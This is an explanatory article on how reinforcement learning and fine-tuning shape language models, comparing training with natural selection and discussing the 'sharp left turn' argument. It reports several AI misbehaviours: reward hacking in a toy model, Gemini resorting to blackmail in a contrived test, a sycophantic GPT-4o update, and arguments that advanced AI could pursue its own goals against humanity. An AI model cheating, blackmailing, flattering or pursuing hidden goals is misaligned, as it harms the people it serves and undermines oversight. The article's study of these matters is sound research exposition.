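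The shortcuts also depended on learning from failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own successful answers. Fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. A successful answer can contain an invalid step, and fine-tuning reinforces that step too. GRPO discourages steps that are more common in failed answers to the same problem than in successful ones.

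The evidence for agents is weaker. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions by searching documents. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the result of the first, the model solved 77 within 64 attempts before training and 81 after. It gained five questions and lost one. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would split at least this unevenly about 22% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions lowered the total to 73.

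Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on the starting model. The string experiment supports this. One version of Qwen3-1.7B already solved 75% of problems on the first attempt and 89% within 64 attempts. Training raised these figures to 99% and 100%, so it mostly made the model more reliable. Another version started at 6% and 18% and reached 45% and 48%, so it learned to solve many problems that it had been practically unable to solve before. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion weights, and most runs were short compared with those at leading developers, so they can't show what much longer training could achieve.

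### Why the trained model stays close to its start

Learning from its own answers also keeps a model close to where it started. Suppose a model fails a task 60% of the time, solves it with one method 30% of the time and with another 10%. The nearest policy that always succeeds drops the failures and keeps the two methods in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is −ln 0.4, or 0.92 nats. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the less common method would produce an equally accurate policy with a divergence of −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats.

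Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement learning damages older skills less than supervised fine-tuning does because it tends towards the nearest successful policy. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of runs for each method. The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no explicit KL penalty, as in some current recipes. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged as performance on the new task improved, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The contrast was strongest in maths.

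To find out what predicts this forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network trained to classify digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across training methods, the KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in language models. These figures use KL(π_ref ‖ π), the reverse of the usual penalty's direction, though the usual direction explained almost as much in the small network (93%).

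A further test examined whether GRPO preserves old skills because it trains on the model's own answers or because it makes bad answers less likely. Fine-tuning only on the model's own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO did. A method that made bad answers less likely but took all its data from elsewhere caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Training on the model's own answers was therefore the cause. But supervised fine-tuning can preserve old skills even better with the right examples. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on the labels that required the least divergence, it forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning.

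They do not know why a change measured on one task predicts damage to others, and they tested only moderately sized models.

### Do only a few weights change?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared the weights of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and related methods such as DPO left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DeepSeek's R1-Zero kept 86% of its original weights even after more than 8,000 steps.

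The KL penalty had almost no effect on how many weights changed. In otherwise similar GRPO runs, 69.8% of weights stayed the same with KL regularisation and 68.8% without it. The familiarity of the training answers mattered more. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, whereas DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights to rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller update. When the researchers repeated their training in a more precise format, the models performed equally well, but the updates were no longer sparse. The updates in reinforcement learning therefore seem to be small rather than confined to a few weights. Small updates may still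 do harm, since measures of weight change predicted forgetting much less well than the KL divergence did.

### How an unrewarded trait can grow

The optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the original model's relative odds between equally rewarded answers, but real training may not. In July 2026, the AI alignment research group Geodesic published toy models of training in which the reward depends on success but not on how it is achieved.

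The simplest one works like the earlier example of two correct answers. Each update is proportional to an answer's probability times its advantage, so the more common answer gains more, which makes its next update larger.

Suppose the successful answers of the model that fails 60% of the time differ in tone instead of method: 30% of all answers succeed and sound despairing, and 10% succeed and sound calm. The reward is 1 for any success, regardless of tone. If we follow the average update in very small steps until the model succeeds 99% of the time, about 95% of its answers are despairing and 4% are calm. The odds of a despairing success over a calm one have risen from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1.

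This change has little effect on the KL divergence. The policy is 1.02 nats from its starting point, while the nearest policy with the same success rate, which keeps the odds at 3 to 1, is 0.86 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a policy gradient reaches the nearest successful policy, but their proof treats training as repeatedly refitting the policy to its own correct answers, which preserves the odds. Ordinary updates can end up close to that policy in nats and still change an unrewarded trait a lot.

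Chance can have the same effect. When Geodesic started two equally good answers at the same probability and trained on small samples, some runs ended with mostly one answer and some with mostly the other, depending on which the policy happened to sample early.

Starting probabilities can also outweigh a difference in reward for a while. In another of Geodesic's models, an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average, because it succeeds in only 80% of cases, while a cheat always earns 1. Suppose that at first 90% of attempts fail and earn nothing, 9% are honest attempts of this kind and 1% are cheats. The average reward is then 0.082. The first update to each behaviour is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, so honesty grows much faster, with an update of 0.09 × 0.718, or 0.065, against 0.01 × 0.918, or 0.009, for cheating. But once the failures are gone and 99%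 of attempts are honest, the average reward is 0.802, which is more than an honest attempt earns, so further training favours cheating. A good starting point can delay reward hacking in this model but can't prevent it if training continues long enough.

The same arithmetic applies to motives. If a wish to help and a wish for reward lead to equally good answers in training, whichever is more common at the start will tend to grow. Geodesic stresses that this does not prove that language models behave the same way. A real model's answers share one set of weights, and training covers many tasks at once.

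### Where Gemini's traits come from

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) tested how much the later stages of training change a widely used model. The researchers gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models, whose training also included reinforcement learning.

The two sets of models scored very similarly. The tests measured how often a model made the wrong choice in ethical dilemmas, recognised that it was being tested, refused harmless requests or answered harmful ones. Another test gave the model a chance to cheat on a coding problem, and the researchers checked replies to 50,000 real user prompts for various behaviours. They concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits.

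The researchers expected a different result and do not claim that it holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The comparison shows that Gemini's reinforcement learning changed these traits little, but OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which included a new reward based on user ratings, suggests that reinforcement learning can change them. Supervised fine-tuning examples may also come from another model, so some traits learned from them could have begun in that model's reinforcement learning.

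### Why filtering the examples often fails

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that removing examples of bad behaviour from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly as a remedy. It examines three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after supervised fine-tuning: the model expressed negative emotion when told repeatedly that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

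To trace the source of date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion, researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3, an open model that showed none of these traits. They kept these prompts the same but varied which model wrote the answers. The date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro but largely disappeared with the original Olmo answers, which came from two other models. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 had a similar effect. These two traits therefore came mainly from the example answers. The negative emotion fell with the switch to Olmo 3's prompts, regardless of which model wrote the answers, so it probably had a different cause.

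The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the date confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, making this replacement for the 540 prompts where an answer involved role-play removed the blackmail, but deleting them had almost no effect. Replacing Olmo's answers with Gemini's for just 89 refusals of potentially harmful requests, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail.

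Deleting an example leaves the model without guidance on that kind of prompt, and it then seems to fall back on tendencies that the remaining answers convey. Replacing the answer shows the model what to do instead. The researchers do not know exactly how the remaining answers convey the trait. The filter may miss mild examples, or the model may infer a general character from many small signs. Olmo may have avoided blackmail only because it rarely noticed the opportunity, so that result also needs some caution.

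### The persona selection model

In Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the answer in each training example changes the model's estimate of what sort of character would give it.

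Some of the evidence is behaviour that probably no one rewarded. When someone asked why humans crave sugar, Claude wrote about "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, it said the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI.

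Research on the models' internal activity also supports this hypothesis. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break this activity into separate features, and those fitted to a pretrained model usually still work after later training. Some of these features respond to sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in human writing, and strengthening one makes the Assistant show the same trait. The hypothesis could also explain why training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes a model behave badly more generally.

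Given this evidence, later training probably draws on characters from pretraining, but a character may not explain everything the model does. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the underlying network could have goals separate from the Assistant's. The Gemini experiments support the hypothesis only weakly. Date confusion declined smoothly as other models' answers replaced Gemini's, which fits a gradual change in the inferred character. But the three traits responded differently to the same changes, so the model probably doesn't adopt or reject a single "Gemini" character as a whole. Long reinforcement learning could also weaken the role of human-like characters, since it can reinforce procedures that no one in the training text used.

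### What closeness preserves

Staying close to the starting model preserves its faults along with its skills. Suppose a model invents a source in 2% of its answers, and the reward is the same whether it does or not. If the habit is equally common among high-reward and low-reward answers, its rate at the penalised optimum is still 2%, whatever the value of β, the weight on the KL penalty. A larger β also makes the fault harder to remove if developers later change the reward to discourage it.

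Reinforcement learning can remove a fault when the fault affects the reward and the model sometimes avoids it. Inventing sources in 2% of answers is a good candidate, because the other 98% already show the better behaviour. A habit that appears in 99.99% of answers is much harder to remove, because a group of 16 rollouts would contain an exception only 0.16% of the time. Developers would therefore first need supervised examples of the behaviour they want.

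## How does gradient training differ from natural selection?

Natural selection and policy gradients both make successful variants more common, and they share some of the same equations. Those equations describe how the variants' shares or probabilities change, but not where new variants come from, how much feedback each one gets, or what else changes when one succeeds. Training differs from selection in all three respects, though some of the differences apply only to supervised training or only to the KL penalty.

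### The Price equation

In 1970, the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the value of an individual's trait, and w is the individual's relative fitness (its number of offspring divided by the population average). Δz is the difference in the trait between offspring and parent. The covariance term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, and the other term accounts for changes in the trait during inheritance.

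Suppose half of a population of asexual beetles have shells 1 mm thick and leave one offspring each, while the other half have shells 2 mm thick and leave three. The relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, and the covariance between relative fitness and thickness is 0.25 mm, so selection raises the average thickness from 1.5 to 1.75 mm. If every offspring's shell is 0.1 mm thinner than its parent's, the new average is 1.65 mm.

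The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses this equation to write selection, Bayesian updating and gradient descent in one form. A covariance equals a variance times a slope. The variance of shell thickness is 0.25 and relative fitness rises by 1 per millimetre, so the effect of selection is 0.25 × 1. A gradient step is also a product, of the learning rate and the slope of performance with respect to each weight. Frank's general law is

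change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope. The metric is the population's variation in selection and the learning rate in gradient descent. Bias includes changes during inheritance and the momentum that many training programs add to their updates. In Bayesian updating, a hypothesis's relative fitness is the probability of the data under that hypothesis, divided by the average of this probability over all hypotheses.

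Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition of change", so it holds whatever causes the change. The Price equation would also describe how the average price of a shop's goods changes as the cheap ones sell out. So the fact that gradient descent and natural selection both fit the law is no evidence that their products, language models and brains, are alike.

### Selection for a time of 1/β

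A closer match comes from the replicator equation, which describes selection in continuous time:

rate of change of pᵢ = pᵢ × (fᵢ − average fitness)

Here pᵢ is the share of type i and fᵢ is its fitness. When we compare two types, the average cancels, and the logarithm of their odds changes at the rate fᵢ − fⱼ. If fitness stays constant, the odds after time t are the original odds times e^(t × (fᵢ − fⱼ)), so the shares are

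pᵢ(t) = pᵢ(0) × e^(t × fᵢ) / Z

where Z makes the shares add up to one. The KL-penalised optimum, π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, has the same form. The reference probabilities are the starting shares, the rewards are the fitnesses, and the time is 1/β. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) likewise treats the optimum as one member of a family of distributions indexed by 1/β, which physicists know as Boltzmann or Gibbs distributions.

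The curt, courteous and flattering replies to the student can therefore stand for three types of organism, with starting shares of 70%, 29% and 1% and fitnesses of 0, 1 and 3. At time 2, the types have shares of 10%, 31% and 59%, which are the probabilities of the three replies at β = 0.5. At time 4, which corresponds to β = 0.25, the flattering type has 99%.

Under the replicator equation, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. In this example, that rate is 0.28 at the start, 1.30 at time 2 and 0.04 at time 4, when almost the whole population is one type. Selection thus uses up the variation it depends on, much as reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's answers.

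If fitness is the logarithm of the number of offspring, one unit of time is one generation. A reward advantage of 1 then means leaving 2.7 times as many offspring, which is extremely strong selection. With an advantage of 1%, a population needs about 100 generations to shift the odds as much as one point of reward does at β = 1.

The replicator equation also shows how the penalty stops the process. Suppose a policy starts at the reference and follows the equation, with each answer's fitness equal to its reward minus the penalty. An answer's fitness then falls as the answer becomes more common than it was under the reference policy. Solving for the odds shows that after training for a time s, the policy matches the population that unpenalised selection would reach at

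t = (1 − e^(−β × s)) / β

With β = 0.5, the policy reaches 1.26 after two units of training and 1.73 after four, and it never passes 2. In this ideal case, the policy follows the same path with or without the penalty, and the penalty only changes how far it moves. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty improved true quality no more than early stopping did.

A penalty towards the latest policy has no such limit. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that many small steps, each with a KL penalty towards the policy just before it, approach the replicator equation. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) notes that the reward's effect can also build up in diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, when developers keep updating the reference.

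### Where the match stops

The match with natural selection applies only to the probabilities of answers to a given prompt. Each prompt has its own "population" of answers, and the formula doesn't describe the model's weights or why it gives a particular answer.

Training follows the replicator equation exactly only if the policy stores a separate number for every answer and is trained with the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change rather than how much the stored numbers change. Even for this policy, the ordinary policy gradient gives different growth rates, because an answer's update also scales with its own probability. At the start of the three-reply example, the average reward is 0.32, so under the replicator equation the courteous reply grows at a rate of 0.68 and the flattering one at 2.68. With the ordinary gradient, the rates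 are about 0.30 and 0.13. A rare answer with a high reward therefore starts slowly, whereas a rare type with high fitness spreads quickly under natural selection. *Rate or Fate?* describes GRPO without noise in the rewards as a "replicator-type drift" in which effective fitness depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the advantages.

A neural network follows the replicator equation even less closely because it doesn't store a separate number for each answer. Fitness in nature is also rarely constant, since it depends on the environment and on what other organisms do.

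Mutation also changes the end point of selection. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) adds mutation to the replicator equation. If fitnesses are fixed and positive and mutation can eventually turn any type into any other, the population settles at the same shares of each type whatever its starting mix. The KL-penalised optimum, however, always depends on the reference policy.

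### Four ways to improve a variant

Evolution strategies have features of both natural selection and gradient training, so they help show which differences between the two matter. These algorithms change a network's weights at random and combine the changes according to how well each one scores.

| | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Evolution strategies | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
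| What varies | Nothing, since the answers are given | Sampled answers | Copies of the network | Genomes |
| Source of the change | A gradient for every weight | A gradient for every weight | Random changes, weighted by score | Mutation, recombination and unequal reproduction |
| Feedback | A target for every token | Usually one score per answer | One score per copy | Number of offspring |
| Pull towards the start | Usually none | Only with a penalty towards a fixed reference | Usually none | None |
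| Who sets the criterion | Developers | Developers | Developers | Nobody |

### Directed changes and random mutations

Mutations arise regardless of whether they help the organism. In supervised training and reinforcement learning, by contrast, the program calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to improve the objective. This may be the most obvious difference between training and selection, and evolution strategies let researchers test how much it matters.

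Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of language models this way. At each step, the program makes 30 copies of the model and adds a different set of small random numbers to the weights of each copy. Every copy answers the same prompts, always choosing its most probable token, so any difference in score comes from the weights and not from chance in sampling. The program standardises the scores, as GRPO does for answers, and updates the original:

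new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised score × random change)

Training moves the model towards the random changes in copies that score above average and away from those in copies that score below average.

On average, this is close to a gradient step. Suppose the reward rises by 2 for each unit increase in a weight, and two copies change that weight by +0.1 and −0.1. Their scores differ from the original's by +0.2 and −0.2. Multiplying each difference by its direction (+1 or −1) and averaging gives 0.2. Dividing that by the step of 0.1 gives 2, which is the slope. More generally, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the expected update without standardisation is the gradient of a smoothed reward, which averages over nearby weights. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic)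 finds that a class of evolutionary algorithms becomes equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in a limiting case.

An individual step is a different matter. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, calculate that with 30 copies of a model with 4 billion weights, less than one part in 100 million of the squared movement in a step lies along the gradient, if the reward changes linearly with the weights. The rest is a random walk. After T steps with N copies and d weights, its expected length is

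distance = α × √(T × d / N)

With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30), this gives about 87, which matches the distance they measured after training on the first task. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0. Evolution strategies can still work because most directions in weight space hardly affect the task, so the random movement does little harm while the small useful part adds up. This resembles genetic drift, in which mutations with no effect on fitness spread or vanish by chance.

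The random search learned the tasks about as well as the directed one, although the comparisons disagree on which is better. Qiu and colleagues used Countdown, a task in which the model must reach a target number using given numbers and arithmetic operations. Across seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by less than five points. GRPO reached 56% and 38% on Countdown with the two models they tested, but at most 15% with the same models in Qiu and colleagues' paper. Weak GRPO runs may therefore explain much of the large advantage that Qiu and colleagues found for evolution strategies. Hoy and colleagues found evolution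 strategies ahead on all four of their tasks, by 1.5 to 5 points, when training ran long enough.

Evolution strategies and GRPO differed more in their side effects. Abdi and colleagues trained a model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With evolution strategies, the score kept falling after progress on Countdown had stopped, ending about 10% below its best, while with GRPO it stayed stable. When Hoy and colleagues trained a model on four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO.

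Ba and colleagues dispute that such forgetting is inevitable. When they kept only the larger weight changes from a run with evolution strategies, the gains on the task remained, so most of the changes contributed little to those gains. With suitable settings, other abilities also remained largely intact. They attribute the earlier results to overfitting on small training sets. The studies by Abdi and colleagues and by Hoy and colleagues did use only 200 examples per task.

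These experiments suggest that training can reach the same skills whether or not it calculates the direction of change, at least for small models that already have useful abilities. Calculating the direction makes training more precise. Evolution strategies still differ greatly from natural selection, because they merge all 30 copies into one model after every step. No lineages compete over many generations, and even copies that perform badly contribute to the update.

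Reinforcement learning is also partly random, because it can reinforce only answers that the model happens to sample, just as selection can spread only mutations that have occurred. Supervised training doesn't depend on chance in this way. But the samples in reinforcement learning are much better than blind guesses, because the model has already learned which answers are plausible.

### One network and many genomes

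One genome in a population can become more common without changing the others, but a language model uses the same weights for everything it does. In the toy policy with one weight, a single update made the polite reply to the professor more likely. If that weight also controlled the tone of letters to a landlord, the update would make polite letters more likely too, although nobody had rewarded them.

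*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) studies this spillover, where an update on one example changes a model's predictions on others. The amount depends on the method. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, which used no KL penalty, training on maths changed a model's answers to chemistry questions by a median of 0.31 nats with evolution strategies and 0.01 nats with GRPO. Examples also share weights in supervised training, so this difference from natural selection applies to gradient training in general.

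The contrast is weaker if we compare a network with one organism instead of a population. An animal also has a single genome for feeding, fighting and mating, and one gene can affect several traits, which biologists call pleiotropy. But sexual reproduction shuffles genes between genomes, so over many generations selection can separate a useful gene from a harmful one that happened to accompany it. Gradient descent has no such shuffling, but this matters less because it calculates a separate slope for every weight.

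Under natural selection, genes can also compete with one another inside the same organism. Some mouse genes get into far more than half of a male's offspring by disabling the sperm that lack them, even though these genes can reduce his fertility. A network's weights don't copy themselves, so ordinary training has no direct counterpart to this competition.

Variation among individuals can also be useful. If one model solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10%, and each makes one attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. Two attempts by a model with the average success rate, 50%, give only a 75% chance. Ba and colleagues prove that this advantage holds in general and suggest it is one reason evolution strategies preserve a wider range of solutions. In 15 of 18 comparisons, models trained with GRPO on grade-school maths solved fewer problems than the original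 model with both 16 and 32 attempts. Evolution strategies improved the average at both numbers of attempts, although GRPO gained more on the first attempt. The proof applies to the group of copies, and the merged model benefits only under further conditions.

### How much feedback each process gets

If a model gives each token of a sixty-token example answer a probability of 0.25, each token carries 2 bits of information. The whole answer carries 120 bits, compared with at most one bit for a pass-or-fail score.

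Natural selection works with similarly coarse feedback. If half of a generation leaves no offspring and the rest reproduce equally, a type's share can at most double. A mutation carried by one individual in a million then needs at least 20 generations to spread through the population, and the KL divergence between one generation and the next can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

Supervised training therefore differs from selection in the detail of its feedback much more clearly than reinforcement learning does. The policy gradient still uses its single score more efficiently than selection could, because it calculates how each weight affected the probability of the answer. Reproduction gives no such information about individual genes.

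Evolution strategies get even less feedback than GRPO. In Hoy and colleagues' setup, 30 copies of the model each answered 200 prompts, so 6,000 answers yielded only 30 scores per step. Coarse scores can be useful when the quality of one output depends on another. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used evolution strategies to train models to judge their own knowledge. The goal was for a model's answer to a question to agree with its separate statement about whether it knew the answer.

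The same paper contrasts evolution with an animal's own reinforcement learning. A dopamine-like signal in the brain reinforces a particular action, whereas evolution selects whole "patterns of life". On that view, the reinforcement learning of language models is more like an animal learning from experience than like evolution.

### The pull of the starting point

A KL penalty against a fixed reference model keeps pulling the policy back towards its starting point. Natural selection has no such pull. Offspring resemble their parents, which limits the change in each generation, but nothing restores a lost trait just because distant ancestors had it. A species can stay the same for a long time in a stable environment, but only because changes would lower its fitness.

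The difference is clearest for traits that don't affect success. If two answers earn equal rewards and chance shifts their relative odds, the KL penalty pulls those odds back to the reference policy's. In a population, the shares of two equally fit types drift until one disappears.

This difference comes entirely from the penalty. When developers drop the penalty or regularly replace the reference model, as in several current recipes, reinforcement learning has no lasting fixed reference, just as natural selection has none. Hoy and colleagues left the penalty out of their GRPO runs and call this "now-common practice".

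A policy can also stay close to the original model without an explicit penalty. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give shorter answers, with no reward for correctness. Evolution strategies reached a reward of 0.89 at a divergence of 0.27 nats, while GRPO with a penalty of β = 0.0464 reached 0.88 at 1.38 nats. With β at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which never appeared with evolution strategies. Qiu and colleagues suggest that averaging over nearby weights makes such ways of gaming the reward harder to find, because small changes to the weights would usually break them. They have not tested this explanation directly, and the results come from a single task with four runs per setting.

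### A genome that builds a learner

Gradient training changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour, whereas natural selection changes genes, which direct the growth of a brain that then learns from experience. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or at most 6 billion bits, while the brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. The genome is too small to specify each connection, so it can only set general rules for how connections form and change.

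Researchers disagree about how much those rules leave to learning. In an answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says that evolution mostly shapes a learning algorithm that runs within a lifetime, including the brain's structure and its reward function. He contrasts this with the view of the psychologist Steven Pinker and of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, that learning within a lifetime is less important.

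If Byrnes is right, natural selection resembles a developer's choice of network design and reward more than it resembles gradient descent on the weights. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* discusses the related argument that evolution was a slow outer process that produced a much faster inner one. Some people expect gradient descent to do the same.

The contrast holds for both supervised training and reinforcement learning, but it is a matter of degree. Genes can specify some behaviour quite closely, since a young spider can build a web without practice. A language model's weights also support some learning, since a model can pick up a new rule from a few examples in its prompt. This learning normally leaves the weights unchanged, so it is lost when the conversation ends unless someone adds it to the training data. An animal's experience changes its brain for life, but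 its offspring also start without what it learned unless someone teaches them.

### Who sets the criterion

Developers decide what counts as success before training begins, through example answers, a reward model or automatic tests, whereas nobody decides this in nature. Frank distinguishes three perspectives on the same equation. In the deductive one, which fits most training programs, we start from a known measure of performance and work out the change. In the inductive one, we start from an observed change, for example in a natural population, and infer something about the forces behind it. In the descriptive one, we define relative fitness from the change, as a type's new share divided by its old one, so it only records which types spread.

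However, a chosen criterion doesn't require gradients. Farmers have bred animals for chosen traits for thousands of years, using random mutation and unequal reproduction. Breeding has a chosen criterion, as training does, but its variation is undirected and its feedback is coarse, as in natural selection.

Breeders and developers choose the criterion, but they may also get results they did not choose. Breeders who selected chickens for rapid growth also got birds with leg problems. Both can look at the result and revise the criterion, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Developers can also save copies of a model's weights throughout a training run and return to an earlier version.

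## Does human evolution predict that trained models will pursue other goals?

Natural selection favoured people whose genes spread, yet few people make spreading their genes a goal. Some writers on AI safety take this as a warning that a model trained to score well may come to pursue something other than what the score was meant to measure. Human evolution shows that such a gap is possible, but it is weak evidence of how large or dangerous the gap would be in AI.

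### Inclusive genetic fitness

An organism can spread its genes by having offspring or by helping relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Inclusive genetic fitness counts both. It is the number of offspring an organism produces by its own efforts, plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, weighted by how closely related they are. The biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when

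r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Having one fewer child so that a sister can raise three more raises the helper's inclusive fitness by 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5. The same sacrifice for a first cousin lowers it by 0.625.

Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger, sexual desire, affection for children and other drives that tended to raise fitness in the conditions of the time. They acted on these drives without calculating the effects on their fitness.

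### The argument and its two conclusions

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that training an AI hard on an exact loss function does not give it the goal of minimising that loss in new environments. His main evidence is that natural selection optimised humans for a simple criterion, genetic fitness, but produced minds that don't pursue it. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, adds that our ape ancestors could not have eaten or mated for the sake of fitness, because they couldn't reason about it. Humans can, but they still eat because they enjoy food, and they invented condoms. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

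The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as sex and good food, which used to go together with fitness.
3. When technology such as contraception separated these things from fitness, people kept pursuing them and had fewer children.
4. Training an AI is similar in the relevant way, because it repeatedly adjusts a system according to a score.
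5. A trained AI will therefore want things that merely went together with a high score in training, and will pursue them when new options separate the two.

The narrow conclusion is that an optimiser's criterion need not become the goal of what it produces. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a stronger one, that in advanced AI the gap between the two will be large and dangerous. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, the most likely result is that it uses up the Earth's resources for some end of its own and wipes out humanity. They don't claim to be certain. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the AI wouldn't have to be hostile, because people would die as a side effect of an indifferent AI's use of resources.

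*The Selfish Machine* discusses a different evolutionary worry, that AI might share the selfishness and hunger for power that competition tends to favour in living things. That worry is about which traits selection rewards, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would apply even if training rewarded only kindness.

### The sharp left turn

Soares gets from the narrow claim to the strong one by predicting a "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to work well far outside the situations it was trained on, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that the good behaviour its developers trained into it will not carry over. Human abilities spread in a similar way, since people reached the Moon even though natural selection never favoured skill at rocket engineering.

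Both writers explain why abilities should carry over better than goals. Yudkowsky points out that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a goal that fits the training cases and differs elsewhere. Soares adds that many kinds of training teach the same ways of thinking accurately, while leaving open what the thinking is for. Clever people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of food with calculations about fitness.

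Yudkowsky also argues that human drives stayed linked to fitness after farming began, and that the link broke only much later, when a great deal of new technology arrived within a few generations. He concludes that a model's good behaviour over a long period would be weak evidence of how it will behave after a jump in ability.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) attributes an argument for the opposite view to Beren Millidge and others, who note that it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to achieve it. Someone with no idea how to engineer a plague can still be firmly against engineering one. If a model learns that preference, the preference already covers plans the model cannot yet make. Byrnes replies that this assumes the preference is robust. An AI that keeps discovering new ideas and options may come to understand its original aims differently.

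The prediction is hard to test in advance. Soares doesn't count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, since a capable system could give them whatever its goals were, and admits that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late. Soares says it might be persuasive if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but doesn't name any, so the large advances since 2022 can't settle the matter by this standard.

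### Evolution shaped how people learn

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that natural selection shaped how brains learn and did not train human behaviour directly. The feared AI is a single system that behaves well in training and then badly on new inputs. On this view, contraception is not an example of that failure, because the people who use it today learned their values in the modern world, not among Stone Age foragers. Pope therefore compares ancient and modern humans to two separate training runs, in which the same design learned from different data.

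Pope also attributes the sudden rise in human abilities to culture, which lets people pass on what they learn. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, the brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in the time natural selection takes one step. Even if culture passed on just one part in 10,000 of what people learn, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times as fast as it does through evolution.

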